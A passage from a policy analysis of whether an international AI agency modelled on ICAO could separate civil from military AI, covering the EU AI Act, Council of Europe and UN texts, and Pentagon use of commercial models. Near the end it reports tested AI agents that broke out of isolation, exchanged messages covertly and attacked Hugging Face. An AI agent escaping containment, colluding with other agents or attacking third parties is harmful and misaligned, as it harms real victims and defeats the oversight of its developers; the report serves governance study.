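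An AI agency could copy nuclear inspections and check whether civilian developers' models were going to armed forces. But nuclear inspectors have something to look for because most states have promised not to build nuclear weapons. States have made no comparable promise about AI, so a government that buys a commercial model for its army is not breaking any general ban. Inspecting AI developers this way would make sense only after states had agreed on particular military uses to prohibit.

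### What the aviation chapter leaves out

The ICAO chapter in Microsoft's book, by David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz, carefully covers the agency's standards, audits and disputes. It describes aircraft as "weapons of war" that governments converted to carry people and goods after 1945. But armed forces also kept many aircraft as weapons, and the chapter mentions neither these aircraft nor Article 3. A reader who knew ICAO only from this chapter could conclude that it had brought a military technology under international control, when its standards cover only civil aviation.

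The chapter on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, describes a military exclusion. Under its founding treaty, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish or otherwise release its results. The exclusion restricts what the laboratory's own staff may do, which is easier to supervise than a whole industry. A similar rule would suit an international research institute for AI safety better than an agency that regulates other people's models.

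Morse comes closest to recommending an exclusion. She advises governments to begin with risks they broadly agree on, such as the use of AI to make biological weapons, and suggests that they may want to delay talks on controversial subjects like military technology. She adds that governments can cooperate without agreeing on a definition of the problem. They have concluded 13 conventions and protocols on specific kinds of terrorism without agreeing on what terrorism is. The drafters of the Chicago Convention likewise did not define military aircraft. In both cases, leaving the term undefined made agreement easier and left the difficult cases to later disputes.

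### New interest in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, backed a global standards body for AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged the American government to lead on shared international standards for frontier models. It is unclear whether either wants such standards to apply to military AI.

On 17 September Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, wrote on LinkedIn that AI might eventually need a safety regime similar to civil aviation's to foster trust. She said that more research and testing were needed, but that Singapore should start building safeguards now. The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* reports her comments and the reactions of several experts. It does not mention Article 3 or military AI.

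Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, told the newspaper that AI accidents should be investigated like aviation accidents, to prevent a recurrence and not to assign blame. He did not mention that ICAO's investigation rules do not bind governments when a state aircraft crashes. An AI agency with the same rules would learn about accidents involving military AI only if governments volunteered the information.

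Dennis Yap, who runs an AI company in Singapore, proposed heavier obligations for large developers than for small ones, just as a radio-controlled plane and an Airbus A380 follow different rules. Like the plan by Ho and his co-authors, his proposal would sort AI by the danger it poses. It would leave open whether an armed force using a large developer's model had any obligations of its own.

Alan Tan, a professor of aviation law at the National University of Singapore, thought that a treaty and an agency like ICAO could eventually follow under the United Nations. He was cautious because governments agree on the need for safe aircraft but not on how much priority AI safety deserves. He also thought any effort without the United States and China would fail. President Donald Trump had rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that China could overtake the United States. China had objected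 after Amodei called for measures to slow Chinese progress. In the 1944 Chicago negotiations, by contrast, the main dispute was between two allies, over commerce.

Tan also pointed to Cold War nuclear talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on strategic weapons directly while the non-proliferation treaty brought in other countries. He was speaking of AI safety in general, but the same division could apply to military AI. The two leading powers would negotiate over their own military AI, and a wider agency would set civilian standards. Military AI would then have its own forum, which the Chicago Convention never provided for military aircraft, but countries outside the talks would have no say in the result.

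## 2024 to 2026: military exclusions in AI law and at the United Nations

While researchers were proposing agencies, governments were writing military exclusions into AI law. The European Union, the Council of Europe and the United Nations have each adopted one since 2024, in different words. An equivalent of the Chicago Convention's due regard clause would require governments to consider the safety of civilians, and of the systems they depend on, when making rules for military AI. Most of the new texts contain no such requirement.

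### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates AI systems mainly by their use, with strict requirements for uses such as hiring and medical care. Article 2(3), as reproduced by the data protection consultancy DATUREX, exempts AI systems to the extent that people sell them, put them into service or use them "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors as well as armies.

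The clause combines an exclusive-purpose test with a use test. A company that sells a targeting system only to armed forces is outside the Act. If it sells a translation system to both armies and hospitals, the system's purpose is not exclusively military and the company must comply. An army that buys the translation system may still use it for military purposes without following the Act.

If an army lent a city its system for dispatching battlefield ambulances because a flood had overwhelmed the city's own, the words "in so far" would bring that civil use under the Act, even if it lasted only a week. Under the Act's preamble, whoever puts the system to civil use must make sure that it complies. The Act sets strict requirements for systems that dispatch ambulances, and a city in the middle of a flood would have little time to meet them.

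The word "exclusively" also leaves some cases in doubt. For example, a defence ministry might use AI to screen applicants for civilian office jobs. The employer is military and the staff will support national defence, but hiring is one of the civil uses the Act regulates most strictly.

The exclusion widened during the negotiations. According to ECNL (2022), a European organisation working on non-profit law, the European Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems "exclusively developed or used for military purposes", where the use fell under the Union's common foreign and security policy. ECNL objected that neither the proposal nor the treaty provisions on that policy defined military purposes. The final text extends the exclusion to defence and national security purposes and still does not define military purposes.

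Police and customs work, which the Chicago Convention groups with military service, is not on the Act's list of exemptions. A police force that uses AI to investigate burglaries must therefore follow the Act, although its helicopters are exempt from ICAO's standards. The Act does exempt national security work, including that of intelligence services, but Article 3 of the Chicago Convention does not mention it. Governments may dispute where police work ends and national security begins. An article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog argues that the Act takes too little account of how hard it is to separate national from public security. A government would have a reason to classify an operation as national security if it wanted to avoid the Act's limits on police surveillance.

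*Recital 24*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the reasons for the AI Act's military exclusion. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, and public international law governs defence, so the lawmakers considered international law "the more appropriate legal framework". The recital does not give armed forces any new duty. The AI Act also lacks two provisions found in EU aviation law, which requires due regard in the flights it excludes and lets governments opt in to its rules.

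### General-purpose models under the AI Act

Article 2(3) mentions AI systems but not models, which the Act regulates separately. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the legal category of general-purpose AI to the Act, which defines such a model partly by the range of tasks it can perform and the systems others can build on it. Developers of these models have their own duties, which are heavier for models that carry systemic risk.

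Read literally, the military exclusion covers AI systems but not AI models, so the duties on models still apply. The drafters could have excluded both, as they did in Article 2(6), which exempts "AI systems or AI models" made solely for scientific research. A company that sells a frontier model to both the public and a defence ministry still has to meet the duties on models. If the ministry then builds a system on that model to rank targets, the Act does not apply to the system.

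This resembles the KC-46 tanker, a military aircraft with a civil-certified airframe. The developer has to examine the model's risks before anyone knows which customers will be soldiers. But a developer looking for dangers to the public may not test for mistakes that matter in war, such as confusing a bus with a troop carrier.

It is much less clear whether the Act covers a model that a company trains only for one defence ministry. The exclusion does not mention models, but Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security, and a ministry could argue that inspecting its model would interfere with them. A court would probably hesitate to apply the Act there, whatever the literal wording. The Act's coverage is therefore most secure for models that already have civilian customers.

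### The Council of Europe's two exclusions

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention covers AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working for them, and requires governments to address the risks of other private AI activities. Article 3 deals with national security and national defence in separate paragraphs.

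Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence says that a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, "with the understanding that" those activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Article 3(4) says that "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

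A government can thus choose to apply the convention to its security services, but the convention does not cover defence at all. Only the security paragraph contains anything like the Chicago Convention's duty of due regard. It is broader than that duty in one respect, because it covers the activities themselves as well as the rules that governments write for them. But it mainly refers to law that already binds the government, and "with the understanding that" is weaker wording than "shall ensure".

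The Council of Europe (2024) also published an explanatory report, which gives the drafters' view but is not an authoritative interpretation. Security activities that interfere with human rights need a basis in law and, where the relevant treaties require it, must be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The exemption applies only to the extent that an activity relates to national security. If a security service and a city police force use the same face recognition system, the convention still covers its use against shoplifters. The exemption therefore depends on how a system is used, much as Cooper thought an aircraft's status could change from one flight to the next.

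The defence exclusion in the Council of Europe's AI convention comes almost word for word from the organisation's founding statute, which keeps defence out of all its work. The exclusion is therefore weak evidence that governments considered military AI and chose to leave it out of this convention. States that founded an AI agency under a new treaty would not inherit this limit. According to the convention's explanatory report, international law still covers AI activities relating to defence.

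Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security provision a "blanket exemption" and criticises the convention's lack of clarity. The label fits the defence paragraph better, since the security paragraph has a condition. The European Commission (2025) reads that condition firmly in a proposal on the Union's own participation, saying that security activities "must be, in any case," consistent with human rights law. A government that wanted to avoid the condition could still describe a project run by its military intelligence service as defence.

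### How common the exclusions are

Schwab and colleagues surveyed AI governance in nineteen states and territories and the European Union. Their sample includes Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China, where companies build most of the leading models. They report that AI frameworks often exclude defence and national security, and that exclusions comparable to the EU AI Act's "recur across the sample".

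That suggests the European exclusions are not unusual, but it does not give a percentage. The survey left out defence and national security instruments because governments often do not publish them, so a researcher who finds no rule cannot tell whether it is secret or does not exist. For the same reason, the survey cannot show how often governments keep something like due regard for the activities they exclude.

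A working paper's other findings, based on data up to 30 July 2026, suggest that exclusions may matter more outside Europe. Only 22 per cent of the provisions the researchers recorded were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the European Union legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Prohibitions covered what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

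A ban on using AI to impersonate someone, for example, applies only when a person uses it that way. If that person is a soldier on an operation, a military exclusion removes the ban, and there may be no other rule that applies to the model. A binding duty to evaluate the model before release would still have applied to its developer, whoever the customer was.

### Two civil bodies at the United Nations

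In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Governments and others discuss the report at the Dialogue, which meets once a year for up to two days. Neither body can make rules. The resolution limits the activities of both to "the non‑military domain".

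The limit became stricter during the negotiations. The second draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the 2024 Global Digital Compact. Under that wording, the panel could perhaps have argued that it could study military AI. The third draft stated that the resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes", but did not mention the work of the two bodies. The fourth draft, of 17 July, extended the limit to their activities. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution with that wording on 26 August, without a vote.

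The drafts do not show which governments wanted the changes or why. Historians have much the same problem with the drafting of Article 3 at Chicago. The limit is in the preamble, not in the numbered paragraphs that set out the panel's tasks. The panel would still find it hard to ignore, because every government accepted it and the General Assembly can decide whether the panel continues.

On a strict reading, the panel could report that a model is good at finding flaws in software and that criminals might exploit them, but it could not discuss an army's cyber unit using the same model. The resolution also has no equivalent of due regard, so it does not call on governments to consider civilians when they develop military AI.

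The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). The panel's preliminary report covered human rights violations, harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions.

Excluding military AI has not been enough to get governments to agree on civil AI. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, and CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports 42. The draft expressly excluded military uses, but Western states objected to other provisions, including, according to CNews, those on sharing technology and on preventing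 a few companies and countries from monopolising AI. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

### The military track

The General Assembly has dealt with military AI separately, and only since 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Before then, smaller groups of governments had discussed it outside the United Nations. The General Assembly's resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) has the opposite exclusion to the Scientific Panel's: "this resolution does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain".

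The 2024 resolution covers the whole life cycle of AI capabilities "applied in the military domain", from early design to sale, procurement and decommissioning. It is unclear whether this includes the training of a commercial model that an army buys two years later, since the company was not designing for the military when it trained the model. If UN delegates interpret the mandates of both the civilian and military tracks narrowly, neither track will cover how companies train the models that armed forces use.

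The resolution affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, including humanitarian law, which requires armed forces to protect civilians in war. It also refers to the need to safeguard human judgment and control over the use of force. This offers civilians more than the AI Act, which is silent on these points, but as a General Assembly recommendation it creates no new legal duty. Like the Council of Europe's security paragraph, the resolution mostly points to obligations that governments already have, and it contains no specific duty to protect civilian AI systems from military ones.

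The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. His report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), summarises them without prejudice to any government's position. According to UNODA, a second resolution, adopted on 1 December 2025, provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026 and a factual summary. Neither the exchanges nor the summary can bind a government.

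The second resolution received 167 votes in favor and 5 against, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. Russia and the United States also opposed a resolution on AI in nuclear forces, which calls for human control of the systems that command nuclear weapons (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

Russia sponsored a UN text on civil AI a year after voting against talks on military AI. A military exclusion lets a government support a role for the United Nations in AI without accepting any discussion of its armed forces. That may help a civil agency attract members, but their support for the agency would be weak evidence that they would accept military rules later.

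Governments discuss autonomous weapons separately, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties agreed on 21 November 2026 to work towards an accord by 2028, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 governments wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed committing to one, and the parties decide by consensus. Several governments want to keep the option of using autonomous weapons, whereas no government openly defended the act that Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention banned.

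### UNIDIR's forum on military AI

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in June 2026, according to UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026). In October the centre launched a forum on military AI in New York with Switzerland and Pakistan. The forum is open to governments, companies, international organisations, academics and civil society groups. Arab48's *تحذيرات من فقدان السيطرة البشرية* (2026) explains that it is not a regulator and cannot bind states or restrict weapons.

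The centre has nevertheless received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The United States and Russia were helping to fund it a year after voting against the informal exchanges. They may find a research institute easier to accept than a process run by governments, because its conclusions are not positions that governments have agreed to and might later have to act on.

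According to *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026), published by the United Arab Emirates' state news agency, WAM, the forum will write guidelines for companies that develop military AI, compile a lexicon of terms such as "autonomy" and "safety", and examine how armed groups might misuse AI. The lexicon is important because if governments use "safety" to mean different things, a rule that they all accept may still require different things of each of them. Aviation lawyers had a similar problem with Article 3, and spent decades disagreeing about its three services.

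UNIDIR's planned guidelines for industry on military AI could come closest to due regard in practice. They are to cover the choice of training data, testing, and technical support after delivery. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes them as voluntary. Arab48 reports that UNIDIR is preparing them with the UN human rights office and that the contributors include Microsoft and Hitachi America.

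A company makes these decisions before a soldier uses the system, and it may have to make similar ones for its civilian products. Its civilian and military engineers could therefore follow related standards even if the law treats their work separately. But a company can leave a voluntary framework when a defence ministry offers a contract on different terms, and the ministry would have no duty under the framework.

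### A Chinese-led organisation and a European declaration

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) names China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. According to Xinhua, the agreement aims to ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair and serves all humanity.

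Xinhua, China's state news agency, does not mention military AI, an exclusion or any duty resembling due regard. This omission does not show that the organisation covers armed forces. A treaty can state general aims and still exclude defence in its detailed provisions, and Russia has excluded military uses from its own UN draft. Including military AI in the mandate would also matter little if the organisation only promoted cooperation and could not set or check standards. Its name and stated aims suggest it is closer to a forum for development than to ICAO.

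Two months later, Finland and Norway led a declaration by 22 states in New York. According to DCNews, a Romanian news site relaying a Politico report, the signatories want AI to remain under human guidance, oversight and control. They ask companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also propose setting common standards, reporting serious incidents to one another, and creating an international institution. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a body like the IAEA within the United Nations but is open to other arrangements.

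Military AI was one of the reasons for the declaration. Stubb named three main dangers: biological weapons designed with AI, cyberattacks by autonomous agents, and robots that kill without a human command. DCNews does not report a military exclusion. If human control applied to armed forces, it would be a stronger safeguard than due regard, because it would limit how they use AI and not only what they consider when writing rules. But the testing requirements are for companies, so a defence ministry that trained its own model could be outside them even without an exemption.

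The declaration is a political statement. When DCNews reported on it, the United States, China, France, Italy, Poland and Britain had not signed it, though the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, supported it. The governments with the most advanced military AI had therefore not accepted even this general call for human control.

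## Whether a civil and military split could work for general-purpose models

Laws that exclude military AI assume that somebody can tell it apart from civil AI. In 2026 the American armed forces were running models that companies also sold to the public, though the military versions had some changes and came with different terms. An ICAO-style AI agency would have to decide how to treat a model with both military and civil customers.

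### Commercial models in the American armed forces

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced that eight companies would put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover networks for secret data and "Impact Level 7", which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon also has a platform for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, which more than 1.3 million personnel used in its first five months.

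Anthropic was the first of the leading AI companies to work on classified systems. Defence and intelligence agencies began using its general-purpose model, Claude, in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used dedicated versions called Claude Gov on partners' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), safeguards on the commercial Claude can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov only recorded a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

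The usage policy was looser too. It allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and did not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon may use its models "for all lawful purposes", but only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs and updates its own safety software. OpenAI does not install the models on equipment in the field, and it says it can verify for itself that nobody uses them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. The contract, however, bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.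 Google apparently has less say, since its contract gives it no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

Less is public about other armed forces. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) list ChatBIT, which the Chinese army had demonstrated by 2024, alongside American systems such as Defense Llama. Developers built both on Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta had published. Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider the gap between civilian and military applications unusually small in AI, and write that many military systems use models and tools from civilian research, often without the researchers' knowledge.

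### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them. It kept the ban on lethal autonomous warfare because it thought Claude could not yet carry it out reliably, and the ban on mass surveillance of Americans because it believed existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

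In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. On 24 February he told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were understandable but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He said he would designate the company a supply chain risk if it did not accept the clause by 27 February, and warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

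The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August the district court in California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It also found no sign that Anthropic met the definition in the law before it, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the second law, two to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority held that the government did not have to show hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought that it did, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

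Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority still concluded that the way Anthropic trained the model could constrain military operations. It cited, among other evidence, Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at a government agency.

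On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed three other rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

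The Pentagon took longer to remove Claude than the six months Hegseth had allowed, which ended in late August. In September, a senior official, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which is run by Palantir, had switched months earlier.

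In October the Pentagon announced that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reported. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the previous week, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. The BBC's account, republished as MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, said analysts fed satellite and drone imagery from Maven into Claude and other models to identify potential targets. Accounts of where one model was running conflicted even though the Pentagon has full authority over its own networks, and an international agency would presumably know much less.

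### A commercial model, from training to a classified network

Suppose a Canadian company trains a frontier model called Heron, and Canada belongs to an ICAO-style AI agency that audits the Canadian regulator. No such agency exists, so the classifications below are inferences from the three tests used by aviation lawyers, Trager and his co-authors, and the drafters of the EU AI Act.

The company first rents a data centre for several months to train Heron. Canada's defence ministry has already said it would like a copy. Heron is civil under the developer test because a private company is building it, and under the exclusive-purpose test because the company plans to sell it to anybody. The use test cannot classify Heron yet because nobody is using it, unless the agency's founders add a default.

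The company then tests whether Heron can help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer, and a military cyber unit lends the company some experts. The unit may want to protect the public or to learn how useful Heron would be in an attack. The result of the use test depends on the unit's purpose, which the unit has little reason to reveal.

After the public release, a hospital uses Heron to write discharge letters while an army officer uses it to plan a supply convoy. Under the use test, the same model in the same data centre is civil for the hospital and military for the convoy at the same time. An aircraft can change status from one flight to the next, but it makes only one flight at a time, so the test does not give it both statuses at once.

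ICAO's staff proposed eleven factors for judging whether a single flight is civil or state. Judging each prompt to a general-purpose model in a similar way would take far more work. GenAI.mil's users entered tens of millions of prompts in five months. If the number was 30 million, that is about 200,000 a day, and checking each for one minute would take more than 400 inspectors working eight-hour days. Software could do it faster, but only if the defense ministry let an outside party's software read its prompts.

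The ministry then orders a version that refuses fewer requests and has further training on the ministry's documents. Under the exclusive-purpose test, this version is military if the company sells it only to armed forces, though the original Heron remains civil. Under the developer test, its status could depend on whether the company's engineers or the ministry's do the extra training, even if the resulting weights would be much the same.

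Finally, the ministry copies the new version to a classified network with no outside connection. If the company did the tuning, a literal reading of the developer test would still classify this copy as civil, so the agency's standards would apply to a model that no inspector could reach.

| Stage | Use test | Developer test | Exclusive-purpose test | What the agency could see and regulate, through the national regulator |
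|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No answer | Civil | Civil | Computing power, security of the weights, training records |
| Testing | Unclear if a military unit takes part | Civil | Civil | Test results, isolation from the internet, incidents |
| Public release | Differs from one request to the next | Civil | Civil | Conditions of release and safeguards |
| Military tuning | Military | Civil if the company does the work | Military | The original model, but the tuned version only with the ministry's consent |
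| Classified copy | Military | Civil on a literal reading | Military | The sale, if the company has to report it |

The choice of test matters mainly in the last two stages, where the agency could do little anyway. If the founders added a rule that a model counts as civil until it enters military service, training and pre-release testing would fall within the agency's mandate under all three tests.

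### A model built inside a state programme

Now suppose the ministry trains its own model, Petrel, with its own staff and data centre. After using Petrel for a year, the ministry lends it to the wildfire service to plan evacuations. Later it publishes the weights to help Canadian companies.

| Stage | Use test | Developer test | Exclusive-purpose test | What the agency could see and regulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
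| Training | No answer, though the intended use is military | Military | Military, unless the ministry also plans civil uses | Purchases of chips, if the treaty covers military data centres |
| Testing | Military | Military | Military | Nothing, unless an incident affects someone outside |
| Classified service | Military | Military | Military | Nothing |
| Loan to the wildfire service | Civil for that use | Military | Civil, since the purpose is no longer exclusive | How the wildfire service uses it, but no training records |
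| Published weights | Depends on each user | Military by origin | Civil | The weights themselves, which anyone can then test |

The developer test works badly for Petrel. Because the state built the model, it would stay outside the agency's standards even when the wildfire service relied on it. The other tests would bring Petrel under the rules at that point, but the regulator would examine a finished model whose training nobody outside the ministry had watched.

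This gap does not seem urgent while armed forces buy their best models from companies. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, because the leading company can change from month to month. He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, xAI's model, much faster. A ministry that trained its own model would have to keep pace with several companies.

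But governments have options between buying a model and building one. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act to obtain an unrestricted Claude, the model would still have been civil under the developer test, because a private company had built it. If he had ordered the company to train a new model, that model would arguably have been "built under the direct authority of the state". A government could therefore take a private developer's work out of the agency's mandate by ordering it.

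### Reasons for a split

A civil agency could influence military AI without any authority over it, because armed forces buy from the companies the agency would regulate. Civil certification of the Boeing 767 affects the KC-46 tanker in the same way. If the Canadian regulator required Heron's developer to guard the weights against theft, or to correct the model's tendency to invent sources, the ministry's version would start from a better model.

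The comparison with the tanker is imperfect. Engineers can add a refuelling boom to a 767 without changing how its wings work, but further training changes a model's weights, so a tuned model can lose behaviour that the regulator had checked. Refusals probably carry over less well than knowledge and skill, since a ministry may order the tuning partly to remove them. The regulator could publish its tests for the ministry to repeat on the tuned model, but it could not make the ministry do so.

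The D.C. Circuit's ruling is evidence that the effects of training carry over to military use. The majority accepted that choices made during training could affect military operations even if the developer never touched the model again, and it allowed the government to exclude Claude for that reason. A government that treats a company's training choices as a security risk might treat an international agency's training standards the same way, though no court has considered that case. Standards on security, testing and incident reports would probably cause less trouble than standards on what a model must refuse to do.

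Excluding armed forces also makes agreement easier. The Pentagon refused to accept two limits on use from an American supplier, even though it said it did not intend to break the law to pursue those uses, so it is hard to imagine it accepting inspection by an international agency. Most governments with advanced armed forces would presumably also object to inspection, and a treaty that applied only to civil AI would not require their armed forces to accept it.

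However, a military exclusion would not keep military rivalry out of the civil negotiations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that governments restrict civilian AI because any advance may help a rival's army. They point to existing export controls on AI hardware and expect similar controls on software. Delegates at Chicago could set common standards for airliners without sharing information about their fighters. But a government that shares what it knows about testing a civil AI model may help a foreign army test the same model.

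They would prefer to regulate military AI by its behaviour instead of its label. A system would receive extra scrutiny if it depended on machine learning that posed risks particular to AI, such as failing in unfamiliar terrain, and if it contributed to decisions about lethal force. Heron would receive that scrutiny when it suggested targets, even if a human approved each one, but not when it processed the army's payroll. The proposal covers the part of military AI that matters most for civilians, but it is still a use test, and applying it would require access to military systems.

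### Relabelling civil work as military

A company that found the civil rules burdensome could ask a ministry to sponsor its next model and describe the work as military. The CIA did the reverse for a similar reason when it passed off its rendition flights as civil, which avoided the diplomatic clearance that state aircraft need.

The exclusive-purpose test makes relabelling expensive because the company has to give up its civil customers, and few large developers could survive on military sales alone. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company presented evidence in court that the designation might lead to cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

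A company could still train a model under a military contract and offer it to the public a year later. The agency's founders could reduce the advantage of doing this by requiring every model to pass the full civil process before its first civil use, with training records kept from the start. The company would then gain little more than a delay in civil review. A government that wanted to help its companies avoid the rules could waive the record-keeping requirement, so the agency's auditors would need to ask how many large training runs each country had classified as military. A country with many more than its neighbours would need to explain the difference.

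### Copies that nobody can count

An aircraft has a registration and markings and can be tracked by radar, but a model can be copied without affecting the original or leaving a trace outside the network it came from. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy in about 13 minutes. Trager and colleagues note that running a model takes much less computing power than building one, so many governments could use a copy of a model they could never have trained.

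An agency could be useful without counting copies if it concentrated on the developer, the security of the original weights and the large data centres. Developers can also limit copying by keeping a model on servers they control, as OpenAI says it does for the Pentagon. Yet Claude Gov ran where Anthropic could not see it, and a ministry that handles secrets will often want the same arrangement. For openly published weights such as Llama's, the agency could act only before publication. It would have no record of ChatBIT or Defense Llama unless an army chose to report them.

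Better drafting would not remove this serious weakness. The split would therefore have to rely on rules about training and release, because nobody could supervise a boundary between civil and military copies after release.

### Harm before anyone uses the model

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Dima (2026) writes in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* that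 since July Google and Meta have also reported unexpected behaviour by models under test, and that some of the models at the three companies reached the internet and entered websites. Dima reports no major consequences so far.

The victim was real, but OpenAI had not yet given the agents any civil or military job, so the use test alone would not determine who was responsible for regulating them. The attack is therefore a good argument for treating every model as civil by default until it enters military service. Under that default, the Hugging Face incident would clearly have fallen within a civil agency's mandate. The agency could also have set rules for earlier stages of development. For example, Anthropic announced on 30 November that until January it would spend an extra six weeks calibrating each new model before training it on large datasets. A regulator could require precautions of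 that kind.

The default would not help if the same thing happened in a defence laboratory. The laboratory could decline to explain the attack, and the agency would have no right to ask, even though the damaged company was civil. ICAO's Legal Bureau faced a similar problem in 1985 and argued that ICAO could protect civil aviation even where this affected state aircraft. An AI treaty could apply that reasoning by requiring governments to report any incident in which their AI damages a civil network, regardless of who built the AI, without requiring them to open the laboratory to inspectors.

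### No equivalent of a landing permit

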